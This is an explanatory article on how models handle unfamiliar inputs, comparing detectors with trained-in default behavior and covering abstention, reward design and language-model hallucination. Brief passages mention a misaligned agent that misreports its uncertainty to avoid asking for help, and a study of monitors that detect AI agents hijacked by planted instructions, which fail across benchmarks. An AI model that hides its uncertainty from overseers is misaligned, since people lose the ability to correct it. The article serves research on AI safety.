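# Training Models to Behave as Specified on Unfamiliar Inputs, Compared with Detecting Such Inputs

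## Two ways to handle inputs unlike the training data

Machine learning fits a model to examples, the training data, and then applies it to new inputs. The standard theory assumes that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. In practice that assumption often fails. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from early 2026, Plaut describes neural networks that learned to spot pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He also cites a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, which investigators blamed partly on a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

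Researchers call such a change distribution shift. An input from a different distribution than the training data is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. Designers can prepare for unfamiliar inputs in two ways. They can choose the training data and the loss (the number that training reduces) so that the model itself behaves as specified on such inputs. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a separate component that flags unfamiliar inputs so that a person or a simpler system can handle them. How well either works depends on the kind of shift and on what the designers wanted the model to do.

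### Covariate shift and semantic shift

If a classifier trained on photographs of objects, including teapots, is given a pencil sketch of a teapot, the sketch looks unlike the training images, but "teapot" is still the right label. This is covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs $x$, $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$, with no change in the relation between input and label $y$, $P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{te}(y|x)$. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to new classes, so the training and test labels do not overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither of its labels is right, however well it can tell cats from dogs.

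Covariate shift and semantic shift call for different responses. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model still gets the answer right, whereas under semantic shift the model should make no prediction. Flagging every unfamiliar input is therefore often undesirable. As Li and colleagues point out, people who use a model on noisy images, or on scans from a different hospital, may well prefer that it handle those inputs.

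Real cases mix the two. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes, since a driving system may encounter its first bicycle (a new category), familiar categories at night, or its first bicycle at night. The boundary also depends on what the model has learned. If a classifier has only the classes "dog" and "vehicle", a cat looks like a new class. But Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky observe that the same classifier may equally have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unusual-looking member of a known class.

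There is also concept shift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes as a change in a label's definition when new knowledge moves the boundary. An input can then look familiar but have a different correct answer, and a detector that examines only the input cannot detect the change.

### Where each pipeline decides

The first pipeline relies on trained-in behavior. A single model takes an input and produces a behavior, with no separate step at run time to check whether the input is familiar. The designers decide how the model should handle unfamiliar inputs before deployment, when they choose the training examples and the loss.

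*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, describes the second pipeline as a combination of two functions: the original model $h$ and a rejector $r$, which receives the input $x$ first. If $r(x)$ is above zero, the system passes the input to the model and returns $h(x)$. Otherwise, it returns no prediction. The system makes this decision for each input at run time, and the designers can change how it decides without retraining $h$.

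In this form, $r$ uses no information about $h$. Engineers can therefore add the filter to any existing model, and when the system declines, they can see which part was responsible. However, the filter can't learn from the model's mistakes. Hendrickx and colleagues note that designers typically use it only for novelty rejection, which means declining because the input is too unlike the training data. Ambiguity rejection, where the system declines an ordinary input because the model is unreliable on it (for example, because two classes overlap there), requires information about the model. A dependent rejector gets that information from the model's output, often its confidence, and is only as good as that confidence measure. Many OOD detectors for images work this way. An integrated rejector makes "decline" one more output of the model and trains everything together, so it belongs to the first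 pipeline. Joint training can improve the whole system, but designers need detailed knowledge of the model and sometimes a new learning algorithm.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if something then acts on the detection. The survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues describes a car that issues a warning and hands control to the driver, and a food classifier that refuses to classify a selfie. Refusing is easy to implement, but the car keeps moving during the handover, so even a system built around a detector needs specified behavior for that period.

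### Caution and correct pursuit are different aims

"The behavior the designers specified" can mean either falling back on a cautious default, such as abstaining, stopping or asking, or continuing to pursue the intended goal correctly in the new situation.

Training a model to give a cautious default response is much less demanding than training it to pursue the intended goal correctly. One response can serve for many kinds of unfamiliar input, and the model can give it even when it couldn't produce the right answer. For example, "I don't know" suits both a question about an obscure village and one about an event after the training data ends. Correct pursuit requires a response that varies with the input, and the model must have learned the goal its designers intended. If it instead learned a stand-in that only coincided with that goal during training, it may pursue the stand-in with full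 competence, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the other. A classifier that spreads its confidence evenly over all its labels when shown an airplane is suitably cautious, but it may not be able to recognize a sketch of a cat. Even when a model could either respond cautiously or behave as specified, caution is not always the better choice. A delivery robot that halts whenever the light changes is useless, and stopping a car in fast traffic is itself risky.

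### The coffee robot and the vase

In some new situations, the training data don't determine what a model should do. Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, there is also a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three.

Suppose three reward functions agree about coffee but assign −1, 0 and +1 to a broken vase. No training episode contained a vase, so the three functions agree on the reward for every episode, and more training on clear counters cannot distinguish them. What the robot does about the vase then depends on its architecture and on chance details of its training run. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it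 can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, and shows that such models can behave very differently once deployed.

Plaut grants that adding vases to the training data teaches a model to handle vases. But he argues that nobody can list every object and circumstance in advance, and that new situations keep arising after training.

Another objection is that "the training data" may be much larger than the example suggests. A robot that runs on a large language model has learned from a great deal of text, which contains very little support for smashing vases. Plaut notes that a situation can be unfamiliar relative to a model's later, more specific training yet familiar from its pretraining, the first broad stage on huge amounts of text. This seems right, and it shrinks the set of undecidable cases. But some remain, because the robot can't tell from general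 knowledge about vases whether this owner minds having this one moved.

The example is strong evidence against relying on training to make the robot pursue its goal correctly, at least where the data don't show what correct behavior is. It is much weaker evidence against training the robot to follow a cautious default. With enough variety in the obstacles, training might teach the robot to stop when something new is in the way, and the robot could follow that rule without knowing what vases are worth. A detector wouldn't determine their worth either, but at best it would refer the question to someone who knows.

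### Plaut's case for detection and caution

Plaut arrives at his proposal by ruling out the alternatives, though he thinks each has some value. Training on every possible situation would eliminate distribution shift, but this is impossible for any system with a broad enough job. The vase example is an objection to relying on a model that always generalizes correctly. Constant human supervision would catch errors, but there may be more deployed systems than people available to supervise them, and a person may react too slowly to approve each action before it happens.

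So he would accept shift as inevitable, try to detect it, and have the agent act cautiously when it occurs. The agent would ask for help, and until help arrived it would do nothing or follow a safe fallback. One person could then look after many agents, since most of the time none of them would need attention.

An agent can learn by trial and error when its mistakes can be repaired, but caution is most needed when they can't. Plaut illustrates this with a toy problem he calls "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the choice can't be undone. Without further information, no learning method can guarantee a good outcome, because the agent can only find out which action is wrong by trying one.

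Plaut and his coauthors proved a more encouraging result for an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Over time, both the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help go to zero. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations and that the agent can compute similarity perfectly. Plaut calls the second assumption unrealistic.

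Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its designers', would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its own objective and so has a reason to ask, not as a monitor for catching agents that are already misaligned.

### A detector also has to generalize

Plaut rejects using a second AI system as a constant supervisor because, if the supervisor misgeneralizes, "we have the same problem." The same objection applies to detectors, including the one his own proposal needs, since most are trained components or take their scores from a trained model. A detector for the coffee robot would have to flag the vase but not a new brand of mug or the afternoon light, and data from clear counters don't determine which of these changes matter either.

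Theory partly supports the worry. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study a learner that sees only familiar examples and must then detect unfamiliar ones from a range of possible sources. They prove that no algorithm succeeds in all cases when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that ruling out overlap is not enough, because any finite sample of familiar inputs fits infinitely many boundaries of the familiar region and the detector must choose one.

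The same paper also has positive results, which probably cover more of ordinary practice. A detector can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if at least some fixed distance separates them. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one number of training examples, fixed in advance, is enough for all such cases. An airplane among cats and dogs may meet these conditions, but a vase on a counter looks like a harder case when the image is otherwise the same as thousands of others.

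A detector has the narrower task because it only has to determine whether an input is familiar, while a model that behaves as specified must find the right action. In the vase example, even a perfect learner can't determine the right action, but a good enough detector could still tell whether the input is familiar.

### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold; here, a higher score means a less familiar input. Recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

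AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against false positive rate at every threshold) sums up the detector without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{OOD}} = s_{\text{ID}})$$

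where $s_{\text{OOD}}$ and $s_{\text{ID}}$ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

None of these measures depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the resulting workload does. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
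| Familiar | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All inputs | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flags, 900 are right, which is about 15%. This share is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

If half the inputs were unfamiliar, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%. If only 1% were unfamiliar, the designers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%, without losing recall, for even half of the detector's flags to be correct.

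Published tests can hide this. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that check AI agents' records for signs that planted instructions have hijacked the agents. They audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

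Their study also supports the worry that detectors misgeneralize. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark ranked the records of a second benchmark better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when it was trained and tested within the second benchmark.

Papers on image detection may reverse the convention used above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, counts familiar images as the positives, so its "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted. A rate of 60% in that paper is equivalent to a recall of 40% at a false positive rate of 5% in the terms defined above.

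Recall and false positive rate also work for a model trained to abstain, where every refusal of a question it could have answered is a false positive. They don't measure whether a model pursues the intended goal. A test of that has to put the model in situations where the intended goal and its likely proxies would lead to different actions, and record which action the model takes.

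## How the training loss sets a network's default output

Designers who want a cautious default need to know what a network outputs when an input gives it little it can use. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the outputs of most tested networks drifted toward a single constant as inputs moved further from the training data. The usual view had been that responses to OOD inputs were erratic, often highly confident, and impossible to predict. The constant was close to the best output available to a network that ignores its input. The loss and the training labels determine it, so designers can work it out before deployment and, to some extent, choose it.

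### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output $f$ for every input. The optimal constant solution is the $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The inputs $x_i$ don't appear in the formula.

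Classifiers usually learn with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If class $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the training labels and the network gives it the same probability $q_k$ on every input, the average loss is $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. This is lowest when $q_k = p_k$ for every class, so the best constant output is the label frequencies. With 70% cats and 30% dogs, the average loss is 0.61 for an output of 70/30, 0.69 for 50/50 and 1.39 for 99/1.

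With mean squared error, the best constant output is the average label. A network that predicts the reward of each possible action has one output per action, and the best constant for each output is that action's average reward in the training data. Kang and colleagues also used a third loss, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, for which the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The best constants are then the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. This standard deviation is usually much larger than the one the network predicts for a familiar input.

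A classifier or a Gaussian model therefore becomes less certain as its output drifts toward the constant. A network trained with mean squared error to estimate ages just outputs a number closer to the average age, with nothing to indicate lower certainty.

### Tests on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on one text dataset. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of ImageNet's object classes, skin images from patients in other countries, and blurred faces.

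They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant perfect separation. For all three losses, the network's outputs tended to be closer to the optimal constant on test sets with higher scores.

The Gaussian models' predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar, which counts against the simpler explanation that outputs merely shrink toward zero. Shrinking could explain the behavior of a classifier whose classes are equally common, because raw scores of zero give every class the same probability, which is also the optimal constant.

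The evidence from text is weaker than it looks. The dataset consists of Amazon reviews, and the unfamiliar inputs are reviews by other users. Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Models tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the label frequencies.

All the tests also used covariate shift, so they don't cover inputs from new classes, such as the airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

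### Why the outputs drift

The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs send a weaker signal through the network, and that the network's output without a signal is close to the optimal constant.

Layer $i$ of a network multiplies its incoming features $\phi_i(x)$ by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ that is the same for every input, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. If $g_{i+1}$ stands for all the later layers, the whole network is

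$$f(x) = g_{i+1}\big(\sigma(W_i\,\phi_i(x) + b_i)\big)$$

After training, a weight matrix $W_i$ often responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features $\phi_i(x)$ of training inputs lie mostly along them. When Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to small photographs, a smaller share of the features lay along those directions. This made the product $W_i\phi_i(x)$ smaller, particularly in the later layers.

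The loss of signal compounds across layers, because each layer receives weaker features from the one before and may also respond to them poorly. If each of five layers passed on 70% as much signal as it does for a familiar input, the final signal would be about 17% as strong.

The biases don't depend on the input, so their contribution doesn't shrink. To find out what the biases produce on their own, Kang and colleagues set the signal entering a late layer to zero and computed the output of the rest of the network, $g_{k+1}(\sigma(b_k))$. This output closely matched the optimal constant for both a cross-entropy model and a reward-prediction model. The researchers saw the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalization layers, which rescale a network's features.

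### What the theorem assumes and shows

Kang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case mathematically. Their networks use ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The networks have no biases and are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. The task has two classes, every input has a length of at most 1, and training reduces an exponential loss in infinitesimally small steps. The analysis also assumes that a smaller network can fit every training example with some margin.

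Under these assumptions, they argue from earlier results that training a deeper and wider network leads to weight matrices of almost rank one. Each layer then responds to little more than a single direction. Suppose that at some layer the part of the OOD features along that direction has an average length of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem bounds the average size of the final output, up to a constant factor, by

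$$C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\tfrac{L+1}{L}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants.

This result depends on the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs miss the favored direction, which the theorem doesn't address. The bound is also loose. Even if $\epsilon$ is zero, the second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so the bound doesn't force the output toward zero. The measurements on trained networks are better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is.

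In a companion result, training a network whose only bias is at the output makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias is close to the optimal constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

Theorems about very distant inputs may have little relevance to ordinary shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied networks that make predictions from tables of data, and proved a theorem that also relies on distant inputs having features nearly orthogonal to those of familiar inputs. The theorem's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although the effect behind it was present on nine.

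### Making abstention the default

If the loss determines the constant output a network defaults to on unfamiliar inputs, designers can choose a loss that makes this default the cautious action. Kang and colleagues tried this on selective classification, where a model either names the class of an image or abstains. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest predicted reward. They did not add unfamiliar images to the training data or use a detector.

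CIFAR10, one of their datasets, has ten equally common classes. Naming any particular class is right for a tenth of the training images and wrong for the rest, so its average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(+1) + \tfrac{9}{10}(-4) = 0.1 - 3.6 = -3.5$$

Abstaining always earns 0. The optimal constant output is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and a network that outputs it will abstain.

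A standard classifier is trained on the correct action for each image, which is always to name its class. Abstaining is never correct in training, so the constant output with the lowest training loss gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% and abstaining 0%. On unfamiliar images, the classifier's outputs may drift just as far toward this constant, but it will still pick one of ten nearly tied classes.

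The network can start abstaining before the reward predictor has drifted all the way. Suppose, as a simplification, that the prediction for "automobile" moves in a straight line from +1, the right value for a familiar car, to −3.5. It falls below zero after about 22% (1/4.5) of that distance, and the network abstains from then on.

The default output also depends on the class balance. Always guessing a class with a share $p$ of the training images gives an average reward of $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.8. If 90% of the scans in a medical dataset were healthy, the same rewards would make "healthy" the default answer. With ten equally common classes, the penalty for a wrong answer must be more than 1/9 of the reward for a right answer, or the network will guess by default.

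In experiments on four image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the standard classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew with the shift. Its rewards also came fairly close to those of an "oracle", a classifier that Kang and colleagues recalibrated on the unfamiliar images and combined with the best possible abstention threshold.

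The experiment leaves out a natural competitor, a standard classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 80%, so the classifier could use 80% confidence as its threshold, without any recalibration. Its confidence would fall on unfamiliar inputs for the same reason that the reward predictor's outputs drift, and it might do nearly as well. This system would be a detector based on the model's own confidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loss matters when nothing else determines whether the model abstains, but it doesn't show whether designers should prefer a trained-in default to a threshold. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available for selective classification.

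Abstaining also has a price here, because the model gives up a reward on every shifted image that it could have classified correctly.

### Exceptions

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which outputs moved away from the constant. One involved digits altered by an adversary, and the other involved estimating age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the outputs toward the constant, as expected. Adding impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, made the network's features larger and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

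If that's right, "unfamiliar" is too coarse a category. A corruption can make an input look less like the training data overall and still strengthen a feature the network relies on. The paper describes its explanation of the phenomenon as incomplete, and it doesn't identify which properties of a shift determine when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

### Do networks diverge or settle?

Older work had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, under a weak condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier arbitrarily confident. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the gap between its top two class scores keeps growing. If two classes have scores of $2\alpha$ and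 $\alpha$ when the input is multiplied by $\alpha$, the first gets a probability of 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved a related result, that the predictions of simple two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction outside the training range.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem requires an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values have a limited range. But they also found overconfidence within that range. They scaled up images of random noise until a CIFAR10 classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels to valid values. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

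Their ordinary tests fit both explanations. The same classifier had an average confidence of 95% on familiar test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, as it should if outputs drift toward the label frequencies, but it stayed far above the 10% it would reach if they matched those frequencies.

Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and changed the loss to penalize confidence on them. Average confidence dropped to 10% on noise and 33% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on CIFAR100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR10's much more closely.

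*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the two findings hold in different settings. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, normalization layers limit the size of the features, and in high dimensions a distant input can leave the output determined by little more than the network's biases. A network that predicts an unbounded number from a low-dimensional input has none of these limits, so its output diverges.

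Networks fitted to $x^2$ on the range from −3 to 3 illustrate divergence. Beyond that range, a network of ReLU units continued in a straight line, as did a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. At $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000, the GELU network returned about 1,100. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are far from the optimal constant, which is 3, the average of $x^2$ over the training range.

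This reconciliation is broadly right, but two parts of it seem doubtful. A classifier can be wildly overconfident despite the limit on probabilities, since 99.9% for one class is within the limit and about as far from the label frequencies as an output can be. Normalization can't be the full explanation either, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without it.

The kind of shift probably matters more. Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its direction, whereas rotating or blurring an image changes which features it activates. The theorem on homogeneous networks excludes such scaling by limiting input length. Without that limit, multiplying an input by ten would multiply the network's output by ten.

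Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that some training sets cause infinitely wide networks without layer normalization to produce outputs that grow without limit. A single normalization layer keeps the expected output of such networks bounded for every input, though it may still be far from the optimal constant. They also trained finite networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with a normalization layer explained 50% of the variation in the target on the larger proteins, compared with 31% for a network without one, although the two kinds did about equally well on small proteins.

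They also suggest why Kang and colleagues saw outputs settle. In very high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the condition under which their theorem guarantees runaway outputs rarely holds.

Settling also has a safety drawback because, as Rocha and colleagues warn, a plausible constant in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme prediction. Anyone checking an age estimator's output would question an age of 400, but they wouldn't question an age of 35, even if the photograph showed a child and 35 was just the average of the training data.

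### Later evidence on the drift

Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on parts of the finding without repeating the original experiments in full, and the results are mixed.

*DAVIS* (2026), a paper about detecting OOD images, reports that these images tend to produce weaker and more uniform activations than familiar ones, which fits the proposed mechanism. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), however, found that natural OOD photographs tended to have larger features than ImageNet's own images across a range of image models. Features may shrink when an image is degraded but not when it is a sharp photograph of something new. That would seriously limit how well the drift toward the default output handles new classes.

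Transformers that learn a function from examples in their prompt give some support to the idea that a network defaults to the constant output that minimizes its training loss. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), predictions settled to finite values as the query moved away from the training range, and the error stayed close to that of always predicting zero. Zero is the optimal constant if the targets average zero. However, a similar error doesn't prove that the outputs were near zero.

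*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports that, on medical images under distribution shift, models assign ambiguous cases from some classes to certain others, so the predicted classes no longer match the label frequencies. This is compatible with the drift, because a system that acts on the top class can have a very lopsided default even when its probabilities are almost uniform. If a classifier gives each of ten classes a probability near 10% but always gives one of them 12%, it will name that class every time.

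*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) provides the strongest recent counterexample. It compares networks with a fallback that ignores the input. For regression, the fallback uses the mean and variance of the network's predictions on the training data, which is roughly the optimal constant for the Gaussian loss. A network that had drifted all the way to the optimal constant would therefore do about as well as the fallback. On corrupted photographs of faces, the network did far worse than the fallback, and its median loss was 8.36, compared with 0.39 on clean photographs. Kang and colleagues had seen outputs approach the constant under blur on the same dataset.

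Classifiers in the same paper did better, but not uniformly. On heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, the network's loss approached that of the fallback and never exceeded it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for one transformer, from about 6 percentage points on clean pictures to 3 on corrupted ones, but for a convolutional network on CIFAR100 the gap grew from 6 points to 29.

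Ziomek, Osborne and Teh conclude that designers should state the default explicitly. Their method leaves the trained network alone and mixes its prediction $p_f$ with a chosen fallback $p_0$:

$$p(y|x) = T(x)\,p_f(y|x) + \big(1 - T(x)\big)\,p_0(y|x)$$

The weight $T(x)$ falls toward zero as a detector's score for the input rises, and the method uses ordinary held-out data to learn how fast it should fall. On the corrupted faces, the method cut the median loss from 8.36 to 1.57. Designers no longer have to rely on the network's output moving toward the right constant by itself, but they now need a detector whose score rises as the network's predictions get worse. The rank correlation between score and loss (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.49 for the faces and only 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power.

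## Teaching language models what to say when they do not know

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show it how to respond. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that fine-tuning also sets the model's default behavior on unfamiliar questions, meaning those that need knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The networks in the previous section drifted toward the optimal constant solution for all their training labels, whereas a fine-tuned language model drifts toward the response that best fits only its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The model makes up details if those examples have detailed answers, and says "I don't know" if that is always their answer.

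### The blind guess

When a fine-tuning question is familiar, pretraining has already connected it to its answer, and fine-tuning only has to draw the answer out. An unfamiliar question has no such connection, so the model struggles to learn the particular answer. It can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. Kang and colleagues use the name "blind guess" for the one response that fits all of these questions best:

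$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$, and $P$ is a distribution over responses that is the same for every question. When the examples have target answers, the blind guess is the mix of those answers. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns this mix during fine-tuning and falls back on it for later questions that are unfamiliar.

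To measure how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers showed the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question, and scored how badly it did. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct letter. A question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, meaning that this probability was below about 70%. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the researchers sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

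### Moving the default

In the multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. For both copies, the answers to the familiar training questions were split equally among A, B, C and D. The answers to the unfamiliar ones were split the same way for the first copy, but were half B and half C for the second. Both copies favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved toward 25% for each letter, and the second moved toward 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

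The result also distinguishes the blind guess from the best constant prediction for the whole dataset. Familiar questions made up half of the fine-tuning examples, so B and C each accounted for 37.5% of all answers, and A and D for 12.5% each. A model defaulting to the overall frequencies would have predicted those percentages.

On TriviaQA, the researchers compared three versions of the fine-tuning data. When every example had the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar examples, the model increasingly gave that response instead, and it still answered most familiar questions correctly. The third version, a control, had the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random. That model also said "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. To teach a model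 to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, the labels therefore have to be on examples it can't answer.

The relabeling teaches the model to refuse some questions it can sometimes answer. A question that the pretrained model gets right in five of 12 attempts, for example, counts as unfamiliar, so fine-tuning teaches the model to decline it. The test questions came from the same datasets as the fine-tuning questions, so the experiments are good evidence that abstention carries over to new unfamiliar questions of the kinds used in fine-tuning, but they don't test other kinds.

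### When abstaining pays

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The blind guess is then the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues used +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. They gave abstaining either −3 or 0. A random guess among four letters earns, on average,

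$$\tfrac{1}{4}(+2) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-3) = -1.75$$

This is better than −3 and worse than 0. As the hypothesis predicts, the models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3, and increasingly abstained when it scored 0.

If a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ points on average. This is above −3 whenever $p$ is greater than zero, so a model that loses 3 points for abstaining should always answer. If abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when $p$ is above 60%. A model that followed this rule perfectly would still withhold answers it was 50% sure of, half of which would be correct.

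The RL runs started from models that already abstained about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. This matters because RL can only reinforce responses the model sometimes produces.

### Conservative reward models

Relabeling is harder for long answers. A good biography of a little-known person should leave out what the model doesn't know and keep the rest, and writing such targets by hand is expensive. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these targets, but someone or something must score every response. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score, and it can hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods) too.

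On unfamiliar inputs, a reward model tends to predict scores like those of the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the models' predictions on unfamiliar inputs moved toward 1, and when all were wrong answers, the predictions moved toward 0.

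The researchers argue that a reward model does more damage when its scores are too high than when they are too low. Suppose that each true fact in a biography adds 2 points to the score and each false one subtracts 3. A reward model that accepts false facts teaches the writing model to invent them, while one that rejects some true facts only teaches it to leave those out.

They therefore built a conservative reward model, which gives low scores when it is uncertain. They fine-tuned a pretrained model for the task, had it generate responses, and labeled each response with its true score. They then trained the reward model on these labeled responses. Both models started from the same pretrained model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. As a result, on topics the reward model can't score accurately, most responses are wrong and most labels are low.

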